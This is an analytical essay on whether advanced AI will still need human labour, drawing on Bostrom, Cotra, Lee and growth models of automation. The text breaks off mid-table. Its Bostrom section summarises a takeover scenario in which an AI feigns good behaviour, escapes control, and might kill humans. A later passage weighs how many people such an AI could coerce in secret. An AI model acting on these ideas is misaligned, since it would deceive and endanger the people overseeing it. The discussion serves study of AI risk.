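# Whether advanced AI systems will still need human labour

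## Capability and need in Bostrom's account of advanced AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have taken over some of the work that people used to do, and many researchers expect them to take over far more. Whether advanced systems will still need human labour depends on what they, and the economy around them, would lose if people stopped working. This is a separate question from how much the systems can do. The answer affects wages, political influence, and whether an AI system at odds with its makers could manage without them.

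Suppose an AI system can balance the load, plan maintenance and handle faults on a power station simulator better than any human crew, but nobody has put it in charge of a real station. The crew at the real station still does the work, and if they all left, the station would shut down before long. Although the system is more capable of running the station than the crew, the station depends on the crew exactly as much as it did before anyone trained the system.

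Capability is what a system can do when it has the task, the tools and the chance. Need is how much of a system's operation or growth would disappear if people withdrew their work, and it also depends on which kind of work they withdraw. Cognitive labour produces thought, and includes research, planning, judgement, design and supervision. Physical labour moves, builds or repairs things, and it remains physical labour when an AI directs it. If an AI tells a fitter which valve to change, she is still doing physical labour, and a station that depends on her still needs people, however little thinking she has to do.

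The station might keep its crew for at least four reasons. Machines may be unable to do the task, as when the AI can read every gauge but no robot on the site can squeeze behind the condenser to stop a leak. People may be cheaper, if a suitable robot exists but costs more per year than the fitter. Law or custom may require a person, for example where an operating licence makes a named individual responsible for each shift. Customers may also want a person to do the work, as at a concert or a funeral, though they hardly care who produces their electricity.

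These reasons won't necessarily end at the same time. Better engineering removes the inability, and falling prices remove the cost advantage. A legislature can drop a legal requirement quickly or keep it for a century, and a taste for human company may never go away. So a test on which the AI beats the crew is evidence about the inability but not about the other reasons.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024, has written for more than twenty years about what advanced AI could do and whether it would still need human labour. This section separates the two questions, though Bostrom does not, because he often moves from one to the other without comment and that step matters a good deal.

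### How a superintelligence would get its hands on anything

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost everything, including scientific invention, good judgement and social skills. He left open whether it would run on a digital computer, cultured brain tissue or something else. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it is good only at chess, and corporations do not qualify because they are too loosely joined to count as intellects. The definition concerns only intellectual performance, so a machine could satisfy it while people supplied all of its electricity, cooling and spare parts.

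Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), a short answer to that year's Edge question and not his later book of the same name, gives one reason to think that this dependence on human labour would not matter much. Bostrom writes that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth, and that human brain power is arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. If that is right, a large new supply of brain power would speed up everything that a shortage of it had held back. But something else would then limit progress. Where designs pile up faster than anyone can build them, the limit would be manual labour, which humans would have to supply until there are enough robots.

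Chapter 6 of Bostrom's 2014 book considers how an AI could move from thinking to acting. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The standard is again capability, since an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation.

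The list also shows how much a disembodied system would have to acquire. It would use hacking to get hardware, money and infrastructure; social manipulation to win support and escape human control; technology research to produce weapons, surveillance or space transport; and economic productivity to pay for all this. Some of these routes depend on people. An engineer persuaded by an AI still does the physical labour, and money has to be spent on something that someone sells. One participant in the reading group's discussion noted that an AI confined to financial trading would grow by investing its profits in hired labour instead of doing the work itself. Its reliance on people would then rise with its power, at least for a while. Another participant doubted that the power would last, since the world would close the stock markets rather than let a single trader own most of what is for sale,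 leaving the AI's trading skill intact but useless.

According to the same summary, Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes steadily more helpful in improving itself. It then becomes the main force behind its own improvement and gains whatever superpowers it lacked. In the third phase, it secretly makes a long-term plan, feigns good behaviour and, if necessary, escapes control. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition. Killing them would require the AI to be able to do without human labour. A system that killed the people who ran its power stations would soon stop working unless it had already replaced them or could do so very fast. The researcher Ajeya Cotra calls a system that meets this condition self-sufficient AI. The covert preparation must therefore include building an industrial base,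 or finding a way to build one quickly, which is a lot to do in secret.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reconstruction of the book's central argument, makes explicit the premise that a seed superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on earth under its control. The cognitive means more or less follow from the definition of superintelligence, but the physical means don't follow from it at all, so someone can consistently accept the first half of the premise and doubt the second.

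The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a similar doubt in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in the reading-group summary. Bostrom points to the modest increase in brain size that gave humans their power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase, during the evolution that led to the first humans, had brought no such power. He suggested that a supercomputer might stand to us as an elephant stands to a mouse. One member of the reading group argued that people of 20,000 years ago, with brains like ours, had capabilities nearer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with modern technology. Another answered that Palaeolithic people had spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never managed. Both observations seem right, and together they suggest that intelligence made it possible to accumulate tools and knowledge, but that doing so took a very long time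 and much physical work. An AI could acquire the knowledge by reading, but not the tools.

In the same chapter, Bostrom asks which sets of abilities would allow a "wise singleton", meaning a patient and internally coordinated agent with no opponents, to take over much of the accessible universe. According to the summary, the required abilities appear to be modest, since human intelligence is already enough. Humans have so far stayed mostly on one planet, but they are not patient, coordinated or unopposed. The thought experiment assumes those conditions and considers only what the abilities would achieve, so it is a fair way to measure capability but should not be read as a forecast.

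### Substitutes for labour, and the horse

Chapter 11 turns from takeover to the labour market, in a world where no single agent has seized control and machines can do human work. According to *Superintelligence 17*, the same reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom's conclusions assume that substitutes for human workers are cheap and arrive rapidly, that there is little regulation, and that the law protects property strongly. Under these conditions, human wages fall to about the price of the machine substitute, which may be less than a person needs to live on.

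Bostrom's conditions remove most of the reasons for keeping human workers before his argument begins. If substitutes exist, machines can do the task, and if those substitutes are cheap, people have lost their cost advantage. Low regulation removes licensing rules that require a named human. The remaining reason is that some customers want a person, which is the exception Bostrom discusses. Reasoning from such assumptions is legitimate, but it means the chapter describes what happens once the other reasons have lapsed. It gives little help in predicting when they will lapse, or whether they will do so in the same decade.

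Bostrom discusses the exception in a passage that the blog Afflictor reproduces at length. He observes that handmade goods sometimes fetch a higher price today, and that future consumers might likewise prefer human artists, athletes, lovers and leaders to machines that perform as well or better. Some of this preference might depend on the worker's inner life. A concert audience may want a performer who consciously experiences the music, and may regard a machine that doesn't as only a "high-powered jukebox". Someone might build machines with the same mental states, but some buyers could still prefer "organic" work, much as many Muslims and Jews avoid food prepared in forbidden ways. Bostrom leaves open how widespread such tastes would be, and adds that consumers might choose machine products anyway if they were sufficiently superior.

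Bostrom compares human workers to horses, as the economist Wassily Leontief did in 1983. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when one can take the other's place. Carriages and ploughs complemented horses by greatly increasing what they could accomplish, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and, on Bostrom's figures, 2 million by the early 1950s; many had gone to meatpackers. Physical technology has on the whole complemented human labour and raised wages over the long term, but the history of the horse shows that technology can begin as a complement to labour and later become a substitute for it.

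In both accounts the number of horses fell, but at different speeds. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts the fall in the American horse population at 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960, while Bostrom's figures imply a fall of more than 90% by the early 1950s. Both can be right only if they count different animals. The slower decline is more instructive about need, because early tractors were imperfect substitutes for horses. In 1940, decades after the car arrived, most American farms still reported horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% reported a tractor and no horses or mules. A farmer that year could truthfully have said that farming needed horses, but he would have been wrong to expect them to keep a prominent role indefinitely, because machines kept improving in small steps until they could replace horses in practically all production.

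According to Bostrom, some horses remain because they still do a few jobs better than machines, such as police work, but most remain because people enjoy riding and racing them. He calls the analogy between horses and human workers inexact because there is still no complete substitute for the horse. A cheap mechanical animal that ran on hay and looked, felt, smelled and behaved like a real horse would probably reduce demand further.

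The analogy with horses is inexact in another respect, which favours people. Unlike horses, people can move to tasks that machines do not do, for as long as such tasks remain, and they can own the machines. Ownership provides an income only to those who have it, and it does not make their labour any more necessary.

*Superintelligence 17* contrasts Bostrom's view with that of the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that smart machines will always complement people, though they will change which people they complement. Cowen had listened to a doctor describe her work and concluded that no machine would replace her, although the work sounded to him more like that of a therapist, friend, persuader and motivational coach than like medicine. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, as the summary also suggests. If patients want a human being to encourage them, Cowen has described the same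 preference that Bostrom concedes. If machines are merely bad at encouragement, he has described a limitation, and limitations of that kind have tended not to last. Cowen's claim that machines will always complement people therefore depends on people still preferring a human when the machine is much better and much cheaper.

### Redundancy, shallow and deep

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what would be left for people to do if the development of superintelligence went well. In his own description of the book, he writes of an era in which human labour becomes obsolete and of a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose needs human effort. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, explains this condition as one where AI could do better than us at almost anything we might consider doing. This describes what AI is capable of, rather than whether human effort is still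 needed. A world could fit Hammerton's description and still need human labour, for example if the superior machines were scarce.

As Hammerton sets it out, the book distinguishes two ways for human effort to become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do virtually all jobs. Bostrom regards the resulting loss of purpose as a relatively superficial problem, and his remedy is a leisure culture that would educate people for hobbies, conversation, art, sport and the enjoyment of nature. Deep redundancy extends to things that people must currently do for themselves. Nobody else can exercise for you, but tiny robots that conditioned your body while you slept would make exercise unnecessary. Study would become pointless if an AI could edit new knowledge and skills directly into the brain. In these examples, the activity loses its practical use because the machine delivers the result, not because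 it performs the activity better than a person does.

In a 2024 conversation on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom described what would be lost. People have always had to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and he compared these necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. The post-instrumental condition goes far beyond unemployment, since even a retired person still has to look after her teeth.

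Bayesian Investor's *Book review* describes what machines would have to achieve before even the shallow kind of redundancy arrived. Hiring people would lose its appeal once robots understood the task better, worked faster and cost less than feeding a human worker. The last condition is the most demanding. Even if a machine does a task better, a person can still compete by working for less than the machine costs to run, until the machine costs less than the person's food. The reviewer thinks the conclusion should be uncontroversial given Bostrom's assumptions about technology, and expects people to dispute those assumptions. He also reports Bostrom's view that automating most, but not all, human labour could raise or lower wages. The upheaval of mass unemployment might therefore come long after machines had taken over most of the tasks in today's jobs.

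Some activities stay human even in the deep version. If human effort is no longer useful, AI could still design engaging tasks for people, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". He made a similar point in Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2026), after Raskin recalled the games that Bostrom had invented as a boy. Bostrom said that we might all be like children again, and that machines could help to make up the games but we would have to play them ourselves. That is true by the nature of play, but it gives nobody else a reason to depend on the players.

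His best-known image of such a world makes the same point. In an interview with Coda Story published in autumn 2025, he compared the future to a big Disneyland where every job has been automated but children are still needed to enjoy it. The children are needed in a different sense from the staff they outlast, because they do no work that they could withdraw. If they stayed at home, every ride would still run, though to no purpose. People in a world built for human enjoyment would likewise be central to its purpose without having any leverage over it. The comparison doesn't settle whether they could still keep their influence.

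### Between "can" and "need"

Bostrom connects capability and need most closely in his interviews. Coda Story's interviewers asked him if humans become redundant whether things go well or badly. He said yes, in terms of practical utility, and that we will reach or at least approximate a state in which "human labor is not needed for anything". He immediately added that there is no practical objective that machines couldn't achieve better, so his claim about need rests directly on a claim about capability. He told Raskin that "all human skills will be surpassed" and that human capital, the economists' name for the earning power of people's skills, is a rapidly depreciating asset. In another 2026 interview, Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, he remarked that many people base their self-esteem on contributing to others, and that if AI surpassed us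 in every field, our ability to contribute would disappear.

That AI can do X does not by itself imply that X no longer needs people. The second-best surgeon in a city goes on operating because the best one cannot be in two theatres at once. A way to copy the best surgeon cheaply would put the second-best out of work, and Bostrom's argument about wages in the 2014 book does start from labour that is cheap to copy. The interviews leave this premise out. Without it, "AI can do X" means only that some system would succeed at X if given the job and the equipment. Before X could be done without people, someone would have to hand over the job and build enough machines to do all of it at a lower cost than people, the law would have to permit the change, and customers would have to put up with it.

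Even if an AI takes over a power station and the control-room crew goes home, the need for human labour may only move from running the station to supplying it and maintaining the AI. The station still burns fuel that miners dig, and the AI runs on chips that people make, install and replace. Without these people the AI would eventually fail, even though it outperforms them at every task anyone has set it.

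Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, separates the development of advanced AI from its widespread use, as IBTimes UK reports in *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*. Under certain assumptions, his models favour moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and then delaying its full deployment for a time so that safety problems can get more attention. During such a delay, much of the economy would still need people to do work that the machines could do. Continued human employment would therefore not show that the machines were incapable of the work.

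## Testing for need by removing the people

Employment figures are a poor guide to need because people may keep jobs that machines could do. The removal test is more direct. It measures how far output would fall if everyone left an activity but the machines, materials and software stayed. An activity whose output would fall to nothing depends completely on people, however many machines it uses. If output would fall by a fifth, the machines can already produce the other four-fifths without people.

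Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, applied a test of this kind to AI research in her predictions for 2026, published in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She would count research as almost fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25%. She admitted that the 25% was arbitrary, and thought that a company that fired its technical staff at the time would more or less come to a halt. Even past that threshold, she pictured researchers still choosing broad goals, each worth years of work, and handing them to thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves.

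### Removing everyone

The most drastic version of the test removes all humans. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a social media post as an AI that could carry on civilisation independently if all humans disappeared and it were loaded into a robot body. Buterin conceded that this would be very hard to measure.

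In January 2026, Cotra proposed a similar milestone called self-sufficient AI. This is a set of AI systems, and the chips, power stations, factories and robots supporting them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Buterin's definition assumes the AI has a robot body, so it tests what the AI could do with suitable equipment, whereas Cotra counts only the equipment that exists when the people die.

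Cotra illustrates the difference with a power grid. An AI might be able to build and maintain power stations by operating robots, while people still did that work by hand. If everyone then died, the AI might not build enough robots before the grid failed, although she allows that it might think of another way to survive.

Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of her definition. Once AI can handle every step of its own production, she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate, because automated production would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years within the AI industry. If she is right, deployment will soon follow capability, and it will hardly matter which one a forecaster tracks. People who expect a long gap disagree with her about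 the future, and she wants the definition to make that disagreement clear.

The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee expects a long gap. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he describes a visit six years earlier to see Starship's small lunch-delivery robots at George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a good deal, but the robots are still not everywhere, and Lee can't name a technical breakthrough that was needed for them to spread. This counts against the idea that working machines spread quickly. It counts less against Cotra's narrower claim about the AI industry, where customers want far more chips than the factories can make and companies don't have to rely on the small profits of food delivery.

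The hardest part of Cotra's definition to meet is "indefinitely". To keep running, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace the buildings, power lines and chips they run on. To also make more copies of themselves, they could at first compress themselves into smaller models, so that more fitted on the same hardware. After that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Very large-scale growth would then use up particular materials and energy sources, so they would have to discover new science to find others. Cotra adds that they might have to cope with their own pollution and with geomagnetic storms.

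Suppose an AI population runs on a million chips, and a tenth of them fail every year. If an industry without people can make only 20,000 chips a year, the population still shrinks. At 100,000 chips a year it holds steady, and above that it can grow. AI systems could therefore keep running without people well before they could grow without them. With enough spare parts in storage, they could even run for some years without a chip industry.

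The result of a removal test also depends on how long the test lasts. A power station whose crew walks out may still generate as much power an hour later, but none after a month. Any figure for the loss therefore needs a time period, and Cotra's definition uses the longest one possible.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The world as a whole is either self-sufficient or not. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out thresholds on the way to self-sufficiency that can apply to a single sector of the economy. She starts with farming. If nobody could do any farm work, the combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%, as it would have in the year 1000. If farmers instead gave up their machines and worked like medieval peasants, she guesses yields would fall by well over 90%.

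These two losses add up to more than 190% because farmers and machines are complements, and most of the harvest depends on having both. Let *B* be output with both, *M* output with machines alone and *P* output with people alone. Removing the people reduces output by a share 1 − *M*/*B*, and removing the machines reduces it by 1 − *P*/*B*. The two losses add up to 100% only if *M* + *P* = *B*, which means that neither side makes the other more or less productive. In farming, *M* is zero and *P* is below a tenth of *B*, so the losses are 100% and more than 90%.

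Cotra's thresholds can be written in the same notation. A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce something (*M* > 0). It reaches parity when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would (*M* > *P*). It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output (*M* > *B*).

An invented brickworks shows how much these can differ. Its kilns, diggers and clay pit stay in place throughout. Over the years the owner adds AI systems and the robots they operate, listed as "machines" in the table. Without these machines, the staff can make 60 million bricks a year. Output in the table is in millions of bricks a year.

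| Stage | Both | Machines alone | People alone | Loss without people | Loss without machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 80 | 0 | 60 | 100% | 25% |
| Adequacy | 100 | 2 | 60 | 98% | 40% |
| Parity | 150 | 66 | 60 | 56% | 60% |
| Past a 25% line like Cotra's | 200 | 160 | 60 | 20% | 70% |
| Supremacy | 300 | 315 | 60 | None (output rises 5%) | 80% |

At adequacy, the robots can fire a few bricks unaided, but they jam often and clear the jams slowly. At parity, the owner would rather lose the staff than the robots, although losing the staff would still cut output by more than half. Once the works has passed the 25% line, the loss from removing the people and the loss from removing the robots add up to only 90% of output, because people and robots partly duplicate each other's work and compete for the same kilns. At supremacy, output rises when the last person leaves, because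 the robots no longer have to slow down whenever somebody walks across the floor.

Parity is less impressive than it sounds, because it compares the machines with what people could do without them, which in some sectors is very little. If giving up machinery would cut farm yields by 95%, machines that could produce 6% of today's yield alone would be past parity, yet removing the farmers would still cut food output by 94%. Parity is probably much harder to reach in AI research, because researchers managed without AI assistants until recently and could do so again. That would explain why Cotra describes her 25% line for AI research as only somewhat beyond parity.

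Forecasters do not always keep these thresholds apart. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that can take over all of a project's coding and replace its entire coding staff. The organisation's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places the same milestone at the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The later wording is close to parity, and a company could meet it while its engineers were still doing a great deal that the AI could not. The earlier wording describes a capability and is much harder to meet. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog called the lay-off wording ambiguous. One difficulty is that a company's preference depends on salaries and computing costs as well as output, so a change in prices could move the milestone even if the AI stayed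 the same.

Cotra's example of supremacy is chess. She says computers playing alone would now easily beat teams of humans and computers if the aim were to win the most games per dollar. A human with a computer partner can still draw against another computer, but only by deferring to the partner on every move and so contributing nothing. Measuring results per dollar makes supremacy easier to reach, because the money that would have fed and housed a human player can buy more computing. For Cotra, AI reaches supremacy when people are no longer worth the cost of their food or the overhead of dealing with them.

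Chess also shows that supremacy can come long after machines surpass people. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Buterin defines superintelligence as the point where a human in the loop adds nothing to productivity, and he says board games reached that point only in the past decade. For some years in between, the computer was the stronger player, but a human partner could still improve its results. A contest between a person and a machine can't measure this contribution because the two never work together.

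### Two domains that set the pace

A forecaster could apply the three thresholds to pharmaceuticals or finance, but Cotra thinks that AI research and AI production will set the pace for all other domains. Her definition of AI production covers chips, chip factories, the firms that equip those factories, power stations, and everything else that goes into making and running AI systems. She expects research to pass its thresholds first, within a few years. The resulting systems would learn new skills from far less data, including the skills of mining, electrical engineering and operating robots. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and manufacturing enough robots.

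The order matters for need, because research is mostly cognitive labour and production involves a great deal of physical labour. An AI company could fire every researcher without loss and still stop within months if nobody repaired the power station. Clara Collier, who chaired the conversation between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that the production of chips and energy for AI is hard to separate from the rest of the economy, since somebody has to mine the ores and arrange the transport. If the boundary is drawn too narrowly, a sector can look independent of people while still relying on parts that people make outside it. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would probably take over the thousands of smaller upstream tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. That prediction doesn't make the boundary any easier to draw.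 Removing everyone on earth avoids the difficulty, because no people are left outside the boundary to supply the sector.

Cotra thinks that AI systems that achieved supremacy in AI production would also achieve it in almost any physical task whose success an outside observer could check, and that human help with such tasks would be worse than useless. She imagines an alien observer who could confirm that a rocket had reached space or that a mine had produced its ore. Her claim doesn't cover work that customers want specifically because a person does it.

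### How many people, and what they must know

The removal test gives the same result until a sector reaches adequacy. For farming, the result was 100% in the year 1000 and is still 100% today, although a modern farmer feeds far more people than a medieval one did. Changes before adequacy show up only when the workers are counted.

Cotra suggests weaker milestones based on how many people it takes to sustain an AI population of a given size, how specialised their knowledge has to be, and whether an AI could simply tell them what to do. She asked Lee to consider an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras on their heads and take directions from the AI through earpieces. She assumed that millions of robots would work alongside them and that the people would do only the tasks left over, like the worker in a nearly automatic factory who picks things up and puts them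 down.

Lee agreed that an AI could direct people like this a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do at a reasonable cost, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. He thought a thousand people was far too few, partly because the work is spread across many places. People climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. A robot might do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, but if the last 1% takes a person, that person has to be in Chile. Adding up the hours of work without accounting for the distance between jobs therefore underestimates how many people are needed.

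An AI population scores 100% on the removal test whether it depends on a thousand specialists who alone know how to keep the chip factories running or on a thousand unskilled workers. It needs those particular specialists, but almost any thousand people could do the unskilled work, and it could replace any who refused.

Cotra guesses that AI today depends on tens of millions of people, and she wants someone to map the whole production chain and track that number as it falls. The number matters most when it is small, because an AI system trying to take over the world could hardly coerce or recruit ten million people in secret but might manage a few hundred. A takeover would not require self-sufficiency, since the system could rule while still depending on people for physical work. Cotra expects a confusing period near the end, when a few people still do odd jobs along the chain and nobody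 is sure whether machines could replace them.

### Overnight, or over a generation

In Lee's own removal test, everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that aren't in any textbook, such as which settings stop a particular machine from developing a particular fault.

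Yet the industry's whole workforce retires over a few decades, and the factories keep running because the people who leave have taught the people who arrive. Lee's example shows the harm of losing them all at once. Cotra replies that AI could learn just as gradually, since companies would profit from training it on the specialists' work while they were still there. She also thinks that a sufficiently general AI could start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. That could work even after a sudden loss, as long as the power stayed on. Lee accepts that by then some AI might already hold the information that the others lacked.

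A sudden removal can therefore make people look more necessary than they are. Suppose the owner of the brickworks could buy robots able to do every job on the site, but has not done so because the staff are cheaper. If the staff vanish tonight, she makes no bricks tomorrow, but if they give two years' notice, she buys the robots and may lose very little. The loss from an overnight removal is the right figure for estimating the harm from a plague, which gives no notice, but not for predicting whether brickmaking will still employ people in ten years. An AI that prepared in secret, as in Bostrom's takeover scenario, would be in the position of the owner who gets notice.

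Adequacy is also hard to detect with this test, because nobody has a reason to run it when adequacy is reached. The owner of the brickworks would have to give up 98% of her output at that point to find out that the robots can make the other 2%. Cotra sees the same problem in AI research, where no company would hand over its research to agents to find out whether they were adequate. Her best guess is that if agents replaced all the human researchers today, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she can imagine tens of thousands of them writing dreadful code for years and still advancing the field slightly, and she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy.

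The owner would still be reluctant to run a trial without staff well after the robots became adequate. At parity, the brickworks would still lose more than half its output during such a trial, and the owner might think one worth the trouble only somewhere past the 25% line. The first sector that visibly runs without people will therefore probably have been able to do so, at least crudely, for some time. Partial trials would lose less output, and an owner might leave the robots alone for a night shift. But a good night's output would not prove the robots adequate if the day staff had loaded the clay before leaving and cleared the jams when they returned.

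## Economic models of production without human labour

Economists can't remove all the workers from an economy to see how much output would be lost, so they estimate the loss using models of how people and machines produce things together. For output to grow without people, machines must be able to do every task that production depends on, and there must be enough machines to do them all. Economists disagree about whether both conditions will ever hold, and about what people would earn before and after they did.

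### How easily machines replace people

The simplest model has two inputs, human work and machine work:

Y = [aH^r + (1 − a)M^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, H is human work and M is machine work. In the brickworks example, M was the output of machines alone. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much human work counts. The number r sets how easily one input replaces the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, a firm with an elasticity of 2 raises its ratio of machine work to human work by 2%, while a firm with an elasticity of 0.5 raises it by 0.5%.

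In an economy with a = 0.05, one unit of human work and 100 units of machine work, an elasticity of 0.5 gives r = −1 and output of 1/(0.05/1 + 0.95/100), or about 16.8. Adding machines shrinks only the second fraction, so output can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20. As human work falls towards zero, the first fraction grows without limit and output falls towards zero. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and output is (0.05 × √1 + 0.95 × √100)², or about 91.2. Without human work, output would be 9.5², or about 90.3, which is roughly 1% less.

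| Elasticity | Output, M = 100 | Output, M = 1,000 | Upper limit on output | Output without people, M = 100 | People's share of income, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 | 0 | 84% |
| 1 | 79.4 | 708 | None | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 91.2 | 906 | None | 90.3 | 0.5% |

The last column assumes competitive markets, where each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. At an elasticity of exactly 1, people receive only 5% of income and adding machines can raise output without limit, but output is still zero without human labour. Neither fast growth nor a small wage bill therefore shows that an economy could produce without people.

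In Cotra's terms, an economy with an elasticity of 1 or less never reaches adequacy, however many machines it adds. The economy with an elasticity of 2 is already past parity. None of these economies can reach supremacy, because more human work never lowers output in this formula, which leaves out the possibility that people get in the robots' way.

It also holds a and r fixed, although AI developers are trying to build machines that can do what only people could do before. Once a robot learns to change a leaking valve, it substitutes for the fitter instead of complementing her work. To represent this change, economists use models that divide work into tasks, which machines take over one by one.

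### Bottleneck tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model the economy as many tasks. Labour does each task until it is automated, and then capital does it. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so a shortage of any one task holds back total output. In the model, the workforce stays the same size, the economy invests a constant share of its income, and there is enough capital for each automated task to get more capital than each remaining task gets labour.

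Automation affects labour's share of income in two opposing ways. Capital does more of the tasks, which raises capital's share. But as capital accumulates, automated goods become cheap. People don't buy much more of them, so a growing part of their spending goes on whatever still takes human work, which raises labour's share. The economist William Baumol described this effect in 1967, observing that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones expand.

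In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The economy gets ever closer to full automation without reaching it. Output grows at a steady rate, capital's share of income rises from zero to about a third, and labour keeps the other two-thirds even though people do a vanishing share of the tasks.

Under the removal test, output would fall to zero if everyone left at any point along this path, as it would in farming. At an elasticity of 0.5, with one unit of labour and unlimited capital, the most this economy can produce is 1/u², where u is the share of tasks that only people can do. That maximum is 4 when machines can do half the tasks, 100 when they can do 90%, and 10,000 when they can do 99%.

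The result holds only if there is always something left to automate. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that either effect could dominate, depending on how automation proceeds, and that economists don't yet know enough to say which assumptions are right.

Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026) look for the effect of weak links in American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They preliminarily estimate that the productivity of capital in a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, enough to double machines' relative advantage in about 23 years. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from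 slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes about half of past growth to automation, though their figures may since have changed.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that the same research forecasts that AI will raise output by 4% by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. AI researchers and company heads expect far more. Coey thinks they differ from economists largely because economists see weak links as serious constraints. The historical data support the economists on how bottlenecks behave when machines take over tasks a few at a time, but they are weaker evidence about a system that could learn thousands of remaining tasks together, as Cotra expects of general-purpose robots.

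### Wages before and after full automation

Some models allow machines to eventually do every task that people can. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises exponentially, as in Moore's law. Tasks are again complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, some always remain above the threshold, but if the brain's finite computing power sets a limit, machines can eventually do them all.

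Let F be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as K/L is greater than F/(1 − F). This scarcity ends at F = 50% when capital and labour are equal, and at about 91% when there is ten times as much capital as labour. Beyond the threshold, there are more workers than are needed for the tasks only humans can do, so some do tasks that machines can also do, and no worker earns more than an equal unit of capital.

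Automation raises wages at first and later lowers them. Early automation makes the economy more productive and spreads plentiful capital over more tasks. Later automation crowds the same workers into fewer tasks. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of 0.2, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% over a short stretch that begins when machines can do around 83% of tasks.

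This collapse in wages comes before people stop being needed. Suppose machines in that economy can do 95% of tasks. One more worker is worth no more than one more unit of capital, and losing one would barely reduce output. But if all the workers left, nobody would do the other 5% of tasks, and output would be zero. Wages reflect the contribution of the last worker hired, whereas the removal test measures the contribution of all workers together. At full automation the two measures agree, because output is proportional to K + L. With ten times as much capital as labour, removing all workers would then cut output by about 9%, and by less as capital accumulated.

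Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and that labour initially receives 66% of income. The two AGI scenarios are based on a 2023 estimate by the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. The last column below applies the removal test to their model.

| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages | Long-run loss if everyone left |
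|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely | Total |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation | Small and shrinking |
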